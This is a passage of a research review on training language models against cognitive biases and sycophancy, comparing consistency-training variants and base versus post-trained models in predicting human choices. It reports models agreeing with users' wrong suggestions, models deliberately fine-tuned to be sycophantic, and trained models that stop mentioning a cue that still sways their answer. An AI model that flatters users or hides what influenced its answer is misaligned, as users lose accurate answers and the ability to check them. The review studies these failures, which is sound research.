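EIT's training examples contained only majority claims, so the authority and distraction rows show whether the resistance extends to other cues. Authority cues are claims that experts or studies support an option, and distractions are irrelevant personal details, such as liking Italian food.

The gain on distractions is the largest in the study, but the starting accuracy of 45.9 percent is doubtful. It is worse than guessing between two options, and the paper reports nearly identical distraction scores for the untrained model on a separate validation set with different questions, which suggests a copying error. On two other benchmarks, accuracy with misleading distractions rose by only 1.5 and 4 points.

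Training transferred unevenly to authority cues. With misleading experts, accuracy on the main test rose by 2.5 points after training, less than it did with no cue, so the drop in accuracy caused by a wrong expert claim grew from 3.9 to 8.8 points. On the other benchmarks this drop shrank, from 33 to 26 points on medical exam questions and from 54 to 42 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

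A model that resists misleading expert claims should still use correct ones. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues attached true expert claims to the correct answers. Accuracy with these claims rose from 84.67 to 89.33 percent after EIT, while accuracy without them barely changed (77.33 and 76.67 percent). The percentages would fit a set of 150 questions, in which case the rise is seven more correct answers.

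Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to verify expert claims instead of rejecting them. The test rules out blanket rejection, but the experts in it were always right, so a model that had become more deferential would also have improved. In the main test, moving the experts' support from the wrong option to the right one raised accuracy by 9.4 points before training and 12.3 points after, so the model may have become slightly more susceptible to authority.

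### Prompts and supervised examples

On validation questions without any cue, the prompts cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 66.2 to 40.9 percent. In the stock-return test by Gao and colleagues, the rational-investor prompt made the bias slightly worse, raising the weight on last month's return from 0.394 to 0.430.

Supervised fine-tuning was less reliable than EIT but sometimes better. It ruined the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on the test questions without a cue fell from 84.3 to 52.1 percent. On Qwen3-4B, however, it beat EIT in several validation conditions:

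| Validation condition, Qwen3-4B | Before training | Supervised | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, wrong | 63.3% | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| Distraction, wrong | 45.9% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Correct option listed second | 41.0% | 73.6% | 63.0% |

The last row concerns position bias, the tendency to choose the first option. The supervised model was equally accurate whichever option came first. EIT left a strong preference for the first option, and accuracy on test questions whose correct option came second fell from 47.7 to 40.9 percent.

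Wang and colleagues read 50 samples of reasoning from each version to find out why supervised training often fails. Of the supervised model's samples, 89 percent included a claim of independence, but only 12 percent used knowledge of the subject. One sample included a promise to disregard popular opinion, then gave the wrong answer to a question about prime factors without factoring anything. The EIT model used subject knowledge in 87 percent of its samples. Copying examples may teach a model to sound independent, though Wang and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) combines supervised training with reinforcement learning, first training the model on 100 worked examples for each type of bias.

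### Training against anchoring and framing

Wang and colleagues did not test anchoring or framing. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several remedies for anchoring. Reasoning helped most, but none removed the effect completely. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Horter, Markham and colleagues trained models against 29 of the 30 biases in the Malberg collection, including anchoring and framing.

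Their method changes how a model learns from human raters. Developers usually train a reward model to give each answer a score *r*, on the assumption that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−β(*r*₁ − *r*₂)]).

Here β measures how reliably raters choose the better answer, and developers normally use the same value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead had another language model estimate the probability *D* that a rater's choice reflects a bias, and set

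β = 1 / (1 + exp[−30(0.40 − *D*)]).

If *D* is 0.2, β is 0.998, and the comparison gets almost full weight. If *D* is 0.6, β is 0.002, and the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

To test this, they simulated raters who preferred the biased answer in three out of four comparisons. Mistral-7B picked the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time before training. Ordinary training on these ratings lowered that to 1.8 percent, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6 percent. The method also raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 45.8 to 60.0 percent. The gain depended on how well the judging model could recognise each bias. Where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, the method beat ordinary training by over 80 points, but where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point.

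The evidence on anchoring alone is weaker. Horter and colleagues trained a model on a smaller set of questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, and then tested it on 100 anchoring examples from the Malberg collection. It picked the unbiased answer 44.3 percent of the time, up from 37.7, but choosing at random between the two options would give 50. Part of the gain may have nothing to do with anchoring, because base models often fail to give a usable answer and the training also rewarded answers in the right format.

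The scores also don't measure susceptibility directly, because they are based on how often the model picks the option labelled unbiased, not on whether its answers change when the cue is added. That label is debatable for framing, where either option can be reasonable.

Horter and colleagues' method separates what raters should prefer from what they do prefer. When β is close to zero, the formula predicts that raters will choose each answer about half the time, although the simulated raters chose the biased one three times out of four. The reward model thus gets better at recognising good answers and no longer has to predict the raters' mistakes. The knowledge of how people err is in the judging model, which the training does not change.

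### Side effects

These studies checked few other abilities:

| Study | General ability | Use of helpful information | Prediction of human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Not tested | Forecasts still followed persistent series | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Accuracy without cues rose on three benchmarks | Correct majorities and true experts still helped | Not tested |
| Horter and colleagues | No significant change on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | Not tested | Not tested |

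Gao and colleagues expect LoRA to preserve the model's general abilities because it freezes the original weights, but the weights it adds can still change the model's answers to unrelated questions. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance. It used a similar method against social stereotypes, and its models' scores on three reasoning benchmarks held up, although training alone reduced the stereotypes only modestly.

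Predictions about people could be at greater risk than reasoning. Wang and colleagues define success as giving each answer the same probability with and without the cue. That is the right standard for a physics question, but if a teacher asks what students will answer after hearing that 90 percent of their classmates chose B, the prediction should take that into account. EIT's training examples include no questions of this kind, so any harm would have to come from generalisation. But the method is meant to generalise, and if resistance to majorities spreads to other cues, it might also spread to questions about other people.

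Gao and colleagues' experiment would be well suited to testing whether debiasing also changes how a model predicts people, because Afrouzi and co-authors have already collected human forecasts for the same kinds of series. Researchers could ask Qwen3-32B to predict those participants' forecasts, before and after training, and compare its answers with the real ones. If the trained model expected people to overreact as little as it now does, the correction would have carried over to its model of people.

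## Consistency training: answering the same with and without the cue

Consistency training, unlike training toward correct answers, can be used when nobody knows the correct answer. A model first answers a plain question, and developers then train it to give the same answer when the question comes with a cue.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a simple sum. The plain prompt asks what 2 + 2 is and offers (A) 5 and (B) 4. The cued prompt begins with "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model's answer to the plain prompt becomes the target for the cued prompt, whether that answer is B or the incorrect A. The method can therefore stop a cue from changing an answer, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes without the cue.

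Most of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Sycophancy resembles the bandwagon effect, except that the model goes along with one person instead of a group.

### Matching words or internal states

The original method works on the model's output. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer thousands of questions with no suggested answer, half of them with step-by-step reasoning. They then fine-tuned it to give the same responses when a user suggested an answer. They chose the suggestions at random, so that some would be correct and the model wouldn't learn to do the opposite of what users suggest.

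They measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pointed to it. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on its own answers to plain questions, with no cues at all. The effects in percentage points were:

| Cue | Before training | Own answers, no cues | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
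| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Consistency training removed 86 percent of the trained cue's effect and, on average, 37 percent of the other cues' effects. The middle column shows that part of the improvement comes from any further training on the model's own answers. The order of the options influenced answers as much as before. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to ignore. Framing effects could be hard to remove for the same reason, since gain and loss wordings differ throughout and neither contains an extra sentence to ignore.

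Irpan and colleagues moved the target inside the network. In a first test, they copied the activations from the plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it read the cued one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49. Their activation version trains the model to reach that state on its own, by minimising the average of

‖**h**(cued) − **h**₀(plain)‖²,

where **h** is the activations of the model in training and **h**₀ those of the original model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share after the cue.

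They tested both versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking switched off, using questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoids the user's wrong answer | Correct on plain questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Output version | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| Activation version | 86.7% | 87.8% |

The output version reduced the failures from 14.0 to 10.8 percent. The activation version's gain is within the margin of error, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini was rarely sycophantic to begin with, and both versions helped Gemma 3 27B more, raising its score from 67.8 percent to about 80. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this because the user in it is always wrong, and neither could the tests by Chua and colleagues, where the cues were always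 wrong too.

### Matching attention or rates

Two later versions of consistency training use different targets. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) targets attention, meaning how much each head draws on each earlier token. The model learns to distribute its attention over the question as it would without the cue.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model gives the suggested answer. They sample 128 answers with the cue and 128 without it, then reward each cued answer by

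*r* = −(*p* − *p*₀)(*T* − *p*),

where *p* and *p*₀ are the rates of the suggested answer with and without the cue, and *T* is 1 if this particular answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If the model gives the suggested answer 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it, following the cue earns −(0.35)(0.6) = −0.21 and any other answer earns 0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every answer earns zero.

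Imran and colleagues wanted to fix a side effect of the output version. Responses to the plain prompt never mention the cue, so a model that learns to copy these responses also learns not to mention the cue, even when the cue still changes its answer. They found this in both models they tested. It matters because a user who is told that the model followed their suggestion has a reason to check the answer. Rate matching mostly avoided the problem, although one model mentioned the trained cue less often.

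### Four versions on the same data

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained all four versions on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The cue was always a suggested answer placed before the question, and it was correct in 239 cases. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. To measure the harm a cue does, the researchers took questions that a model answers correctly on its own and counted how often a wrong cue made it switch to the suggested option:

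| Switches to a wrong suggestion | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Output | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Activation | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| Attention | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

All four versions weakened the effect of the trained cue. They weakened other cues less, and the output version on Llama did not weaken them at all. Rate matching looks best, though part of its apparent advantage on Gemma comes from a preference for one letter. That model answered D to 54 percent of plain questions, and a model that favours one letter is less likely to follow any cue that names another.

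### Correct cues lose their influence too

The researchers then checked whether the trained models still benefit from good suggestions. They took questions that a model gets wrong on its own and suggested either the correct option or a different wrong one. With the cue placed before the options, the models gave the suggested answer this often before and after training:

| | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
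|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Activation | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Rate matching | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

(The starting figures differ because each row uses the questions that the original and the trained model both got wrong.)

Training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones. This is a hard test, because a model that doesn't know the answer has little basis for telling correct cues from wrong ones. Even before training, the models followed correct cues only slightly more often.

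A second comparison is fairer, because a model could do well on it just by using its own uncertainty, ignoring suggestions on questions it can answer and accepting them on the rest. Gupta and colleagues compared the fall in harmful switches on questions the model can answer with the fall in helpful switches on questions it can't. They call a method selective if the helpful fall is at most half the harmful one. Over all cue positions, helpful switches fell 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as harmful ones for every version except the output version on Llama, where the ratio was 3.6 because harmful switches hardly fell.

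The team did not plan several of these comparisons in advance. But it had predicted in writing that every version would make models follow correct cues less often, and this happened in every training run on both models.

### The effect depends on where the cue stands

Training always put the cue before the question. When the researchers moved it, much of the protection disappeared. For Llama, the share of harmful switches that each version removed was:

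| Position of the cue | Output | Activation | Attention | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question (as in training) | 72.0% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| Just before the options | 45.5% | 69.8% | 66.5% | 92.3% |
| Just after the options | −15.2% | 9.5% | 7.4% | 74.7% |
| At the end of the prompt | −20.7% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 61.5% |

A negative number means that the trained model switched more often than the original. Rate matching held up well on Llama. It also appeared to hold up on Gemma, but not after the researchers corrected for the preference for D. Unfamiliar wording doesn't explain the pattern, because when the cue came before the options, training weakened the effect of new phrasings about as much as that of familiar ones. Late cues were also stronger before training, but the gap remained when the researchers compared early and late cues of similar strength.

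A model that had learned to treat unsupported suggestions as poor evidence would discount them anywhere in the prompt. Chua and colleagues had varied the suggestion's position in their training data. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, the output version also worked on suggestions at the end of the prompt, where it removed 93 percent of harmful switches on Gemma and 55 percent on Llama. But it also removed more of the helpful switches than before, so the models got better at ignoring suggestions without getting better at judging them.

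### The cue-carrying heads stay in use

The same three researchers had earlier found a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. Here they reset seven such heads in Gemma and three in Llama to their values on the plain prompt. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the trained models' remaining cue errors, depending on the model and the version. Before training, it had corrected 82 percent of cue errors in Gemma and 65 percent in Llama. Resetting random heads in the same layers never corrected more than 12 percent.

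Most of the remaining errors came from cues that the training had not covered, so it is not very surprising that they still arise through the same mechanism as before. The errors that the trained cue still caused are a stricter test. Resetting the heads corrected 88 to 97 percent of them in Gemma and 72 to 85 percent in Llama, though some of these groups are tiny, with only five errors for rate matching on Llama.

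To find where training had changed the model, the team copied a trained model's attention weights into the original, one block of layers at a time. For the activation and attention versions, copying either of the two blocks before the heads that carry the cue reproduced 49 to 73 percent of the improvement, while copying the layers after those heads reproduced at most 8 percent. These versions seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the heads and leave the heads intact.

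### Why ignoring every cue is the best solution

The objective itself explains the loss of helpful cues. Let π₀(*y* | *q*) be the original model's probability of answer *y* to the plain question *q*, and π(*y* | *q*, *c*) the trained model's probability when the cue *c* is present. In the output version, the average loss on a question is

−Σ π₀(*y* | *q*) log π(*y* | *q*, *c*),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is smallest when π(*y* | *q*, *c*) = π₀(*y* | *q*) for every answer. The cue doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the ideal model gives it no weight, whether it is right or wrong.

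If a model finds the correct option 30 percent of the time by itself and 80 percent of the time after a well-informed user suggests it, the loss penalizes the 50-point gain and pushes the model back toward 30 percent. The training data of Gupta and colleagues had this problem. Of the 239 questions with a correct cue, 144 for Gemma and 114 for Llama had a different answer as the target, which trained the model to reject a correct suggestion.

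The other three versions also reach their minimum when the cue makes no difference to what they compare. None of them depends on whether the answer is correct. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a consistency objective generally needs a second term, tied to correct answers or rewards, to rule out trivial solutions. One such solution is giving the same answer to every question, which is perfectly consistent. Gupta and colleagues ran into this problem with rate matching. At most of the learning rates they tried (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights), it made Gemma respond in virtually the same way to everything, and they had to discard those models.

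The training data also gave the models no reason to trust a suggestion. The cue was right about 20 percent of the time, and most of the questions had four options, so a random guess would have done slightly better. Ignoring such a cue is the correct policy, but it becomes harmful when a model applies it to users who know what they are talking about.

Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the training targets of the output version. In one variant, they shifted the model's plain answers toward the cue, as if the cue were right 80 percent of the time. In another, they kept correct answers, replaced wrong ones when the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. Neither variant made the models selective about when to follow the cue. On Gemma, the second variant mostly weakened the training, reducing helpful switches by 24 points and harmful ones by 23, compared with 38 and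 30 for the ordinary output version.

### Why Epistemic Independence Training may differ

Epistemic Independence Training, which rewards correct answers, seemed to escape this problem. After it, Qwen3-4B still benefited from correct majorities and true expert claims.

Model size is an unlikely explanation, since Qwen3-4B falls between the two models that Gupta and colleagues tested. They also cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna, who trained two reasoning models with 32 billion weights toward a target equivalent to the output version's. Those models also became less willing to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer, so neither a larger model nor written reasoning is enough to prevent this effect.

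The reward is a more likely reason. A model earns the full point for a right answer even if the majority helped it get there, and nothing trains it to give the answer it would have given alone. Gupta and colleagues also suspect that objectives of this kind preserve the influence of correct cues. But their second variant also used the correct answers, and it failed. Perhaps the models also need to reason before they answer. Checking a suggested option is often easier than finding the right one unaided, and a model that must reply with one letter has no chance to check first.

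The two results are hard to compare because the questions for Qwen3-4B had two options and the separate test of expert claims included no wrong claims. Nobody has run the paired test, with correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions, on that model. Until somebody does, the case for rewarding correctness depends more on reasoning about the objectives than on measurements.

### When the plain answer is already biased

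Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned models on problems in which a user proposes a greatest common divisor and the model confirms it. The user was always right in these examples, but the fine-tuned models also confirmed wrong answers. The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models, including the output and activation versions. In most of the others, the model chooses among its own answers or revises them.

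Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base Llama 3.1 models, which the fine-tuning had made sycophantic. In the instruction-tuned models, it lowered sycophancy by an average of 0.2 points. Across all the models with up to 20 billion weights, the activation version of the training raised sycophancy by 18.8 points and the output version raised it by 10.0, although the output version lowered it in about a third of the runs.

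Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' starting point. Their own models were already systematically sycophantic, so the target answers were often sycophantic too, and training spread the fault. They credit earlier training on human feedback with protecting the instruction-tuned models. Because Africa and Mani's sycophantic models had been deliberately given the fault, an ordinary base model may react less strongly. Still, the result is a reason to make sure a model's answers without the cue are sound before training it to be consistent.

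Framing poses a further difficulty because the prompt has no neutral version. It has to describe the disease programmes in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. Rate matching could work here, since Imran and colleagues allow the target to be an average over several prompts. If a model chose the certain option 72 percent of the time with one wording and 22 percent with the other, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, training would move both rates toward 47 percent. The framing effect would disappear, but there is no more reason to consider 47 percent rational than 72 or 22. None of these studies tested framing, and none used a random number as an anchor.

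### What could happen to predictions about people

None of them asked a model to predict a person's answer either. As with Epistemic Independence Training, the training could generalise to such questions, and this risk probably differs between the versions. Rate matching restricts only how often the model gives the suggested answer. The activation version, if it worked perfectly, would make the model's internal state at the end of the prompt the same with and without the cue, so the first word of its answer could not depend on the cue. A model that generalised this to every kind of question could not predict how a student would react to a classmate's suggestion.

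In practice, the match is far from perfect. In Gemma, the attention heads that read the trained cue attended to it only 11 to 14 percent less after the activation and attention versions of the training. The information is therefore still available, and the heads that carry it to the answer still work. A model could use both to predict how someone who has heard the suggestion would answer.

But the survival of these heads after training is not evidence that the model uses them to predict how people respond, since those predictions may depend on other parts of the network. Even if they depend on the same heads, the training may weaken the signal on every question that contains a suggestion, including questions about how other people would respond to it.

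Gautam and colleagues report the closest result on imitation. A list of biographical facts in the prompt can lead a model to answer as the person they describe, even if nobody asks it to. The researchers used facts about one historical figure to train Gemma-3-27B to answer as it would without them. After the output version of this training, the model no longer took on the identity of any of the 44 figures in the test, 43 of whom were not used in this training. The attention version gave only partial protection. Resisting these cues is useful in an assistant, but a base model imitates many different writers by inferring from context who is speaking. The test doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to imitate, because a model that ignores hints about who it is may still play a character when a user asks it to.

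## Comparisons with human data: base models against post-trained models

None of these debiasing studies tested predictions about people. The closest evidence comes from comparing base models with their post-trained versions, because ordinary post-training also pushes a model toward correct answers. Two large studies from 2026 made this comparison using data from real participants, and their results appear to contradict each other. One found that post-training makes models fit the human data worse in every kind of experiment. The other found that post-training worsens the fit in long games but makes models better at predicting simple choices.

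### Scoring a model on 26 million human responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) pools hundreds of behavioural experiments into a dataset called Psych-201, which holds 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, starting with the instructions. In one transcript, the participant presses one of two keys to say whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist. At each point where the person responded, the model assigns a probability to that response based on the transcript so far, including the person's earlier responses.

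The score for each response is the negative log-likelihood, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what the person did. Lower scores are better, and a model that was certain and right would score 0. Suppose 70 of 100 people press the left key. A model's average score then depends on the probability it gives to the left key:

| Model's probability for the left key | Average score | Responses that match the model's favourite |
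|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 85% | 0.68 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.69 | no favourite |
| 40% | 0.79 | 30% |
| 95% | 0.93 | 70% |

A model scores best by predicting the true share. One that predicts 95 percent scores worse than one that predicts 50 percent, even though it favors the more popular key, because the 30 people who press the other key worsen its score so much.

Binz and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores of the base model and its post-trained version, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive value means that the post-trained model fits people worse. The average *d* across experiments was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. The base model fit people better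 in almost every direct comparison.

These effects are very small by the usual convention, which counts 0.2 as a small effect. But *d* is calculated by dividing by a standard deviation, which is large when people are hard to predict. In the example above, a model that predicts 85 percent instead of 70 has a *d* of about 0.12 if it is calculated over single responses. An error of 15 percentage points could matter a lot to someone who relies on the prediction. The real differences may not resemble this example, since the same *d* can come from a few large errors or many small ones.

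Post-training changes which response a model ranks as most likely, as well as how much probability it assigns to that response. In the experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted the person's response correctly less often than base models did. Overconfidence alone, as in the 95 percent example, would not explain this, because the models would still pick the most common response as often as before.

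The gap has grown with newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average *d* was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people, so pretraining and post-training are having opposite effects. This pattern is consistent with heavier post-training doing more damage, although much else about the models changed between generations.

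Post-training worsened the fit to human data in every domain in the study, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the mental shortcuts people use in reasoning tasks, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them, which would be the kind of loss this report asks about. The psycholinguistics result needs another explanation, because judging whether "bunkpunk" is a word has little to do with rationality. Binz and colleagues point out that a base model is above all a model of human language, and that later training has other aims. At least part of the loss therefore seems unrelated to correcting biases.

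The transcripts may also affect the comparison because they address the participant as "you". A base model continues the text, but a model trained as an assistant may take "you" to mean itself and press the key for its own best answer. Its score would then reflect its own answers more than its ability to predict people's choices.

### Describing the person does not help

Binz and colleagues found that describing the participant made almost no difference to how well base and instruction-tuned models predicted responses. A description might have helped if the post-trained models had trouble working out whose responses to predict. The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The effect ranged from a *d* of −0.02 (slightly worse) to 0.02 (slightly better).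 It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

The transcript may explain part of this result. After 50 responses, it already shows a person's habits, so knowing their age may add little. Descriptions could help more at the start of a session, or when nothing else is known about the person.

Descriptions of people don't seem to help much with predicting groups either. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked models to predict how a whole population's answers to a question divide among the options. When the prompt instead named a group within the population, such as people of a certain age or religion, the scores of all five models compared fell. The fall was smallest for gender, at 1.2 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, and largest for how religious people are, at 9.9 points. The comparison used the questions on which groups differ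 most, so this is probably close to the worst case. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which tests models on cultural norms and personal choices, found that matching the description to the human subgroup often did not improve the predicted response rates. DeepSeek's average error rose from 9.2 to 12.8 percentage points.

### Games of many rounds

In the second study, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. In each round of persuasion, a seller recommends a product and the buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation. The fourth kind consists of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, played ten times in a row.

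The prompt ended in a half-written data record, so that the next token would be the player's decision. For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between the probability it gave to a decision, such as accepting an offer, and what people did. They then counted in how many pairs each version had the higher correlation:

| Human decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
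|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated classic games | 81 | 13 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the first four rows, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. The differences can be large. In bargaining, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and −0.27 for the post-trained version, which therefore tended to predict acceptance where people refused.

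The 235 comparisons are about half of the 480 possible with 120 pairs of models and four kinds of game. The researchers dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the possible decisions, or if neither reached a correlation of 0.3. The second rule somewhat favours base models. Post-trained models rarely reach 0.3 in these games, so the remaining comparisons are mostly ones in which the base model did well. Without any filter, base models still won 380 of the 480 comparisons, or 79 percent, compared with 91 percent after filtering.

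To test whether the post-trained models were just playing the game themselves, Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human participant had decided. Base models won 105 of these comparisons and lost 3. They also kept their advantage when prompts described the player as fair-minded, selfish or guided by gut feeling. Explicitly asking for a prediction is therefore not enough to reverse the effect of post-training, at least when the model has to give its decision without reasoning first.

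Base models predict people well only if the text makes it obvious that a decision comes next. When the prompt ended in plain words such as "Answer:" instead of the data record, the probability they assigned to the possible decisions fell from about 90 percent to below 10. Another limitation is that the human participants' opponents in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion were language models. The participants saw a name and did not know they were facing a model.

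### A shift toward the textbook answer

The lower half of the table shows the reversal. The post-trained models did better in the first round of a game, before the players had any history. From the second round on, they lost heavily to the base models, by 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation. Of the post-trained models' leads, only the one in first-round bargaining is statistically clear. The others, 39 to 33 and 30 to 23, could easily arise by chance.

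Shapira and colleagues then compared the models on games that people play only once, using about 93,000 decisions in 2,416 games, and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. Post-trained models did better than base models in 80 percent of the comparisons for the games and 69 percent for the lotteries.

Their explanation is that post-training gives a model a normative bias, meaning that it predicts people will do what they ought to do. In a one-shot game, the textbook answer is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The shares of people who chose each option correlated at 0.62 with the equilibrium. The predictions of post-trained models correlated with it at 0.41 on average, against 0.28 for base models, and the post-trained model had the higher correlation in 59 of 76 pairs. Predicting behaviour closer to the textbook answer improves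 accuracy in these games, where people roughly follow it, but reduces accuracy over many rounds, where people retaliate, return favours and bluff.

However, the one-shot result needs checking, because the paper's list of correlations with human choices for each pair shows only values between about −0.13 and 0.16 for the one-shot games. Correlations this low would mean that hardly any model predicts people, and the rule that one model in each pair must reach 0.3 would exclude every pair. The list may contain an error. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the lotteries and the first round of bargaining are safer evidence for a reversal.

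Models' own choices show a similar shift. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between risky prospects, and compared both with an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The choices of the leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for models that answer directly and 0.14 for people. Among open models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently closer to the agent than their conversational counterparts, so this training is the likely cause.

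A model that keeps its biases is not automatically a good stand-in for people. No leading model of either type had a correlation above 0.42 with people's choices, and the conversational models reacted more strongly than the participants to gain and loss wording. The study used only three pairs of prospects, chosen because people's choices in them depart from the highest expected payoff, so people would be closer to the rational agent in most everyday choices.

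### Why the two studies disagree

Lotteries and economic games also appear in Psych-201, and both studies even draw on the same experiments for one-shot and repeated games. Yet Binz and colleagues report a loss in every domain. Part of the answer is that the two studies score models differently. The negative log-likelihood measures how close a model's probabilities are to what individuals do. For one-shot games and lotteries, Shapira and colleagues measured whether a model's probabilities rise and fall with the share of people who choose an option, and a correlation doesn't change if all the probabilities are too extreme. Here are two invented models that predict how many people take each of three gambles:

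| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Correlation with people | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 50% | 70% | | |
| Cautious model | 45% | 40% | 65% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Overconfident model | 5% | 50% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The overconfident model scores higher on correlation but lower on likelihood. If post-training makes a model overconfident in this way, a study that measures correlation will report an improvement and a study that measures likelihood will report a loss, and both will be right. Which score matters depends on the use. A shop that wants to know which of three offers will sell best needs the model to rank them correctly, while a shop deciding how much stock to buy needs it to predict each offer's share of sales.

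Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because the post-trained models in Psych-201 also picked the wrong response more often. The datasets also differ in how much information they give the models about each person. In the lottery data of Shapira and colleagues, each problem stands alone. A participant in Psych-201 may work through dozens of lotteries in one session, and the model sees every earlier choice. Predicting the next choice then depends partly on picking up that person's habits, as it does in the later rounds of a game. Post-training may harm this ability in particular. The change after the first round of bargaining suggests this, but neither study tested it directly. Researchers could test it by removing the earlier choices from the Psych-201 transcripts and checking whether the base models lose their lead.

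The result also depends on the model family. In the single-pair results for lotteries, the post-trained version did better in all eight Llama pairs. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base version did better in 21, the post-trained version in 8, and 3 were level. The reversal is far from universal even on the measure that shows it, and the two studies mostly agree on Qwen models. Pairs from the same family also resemble one another, so the 90 comparisons provide less information than 90 independent tests would.

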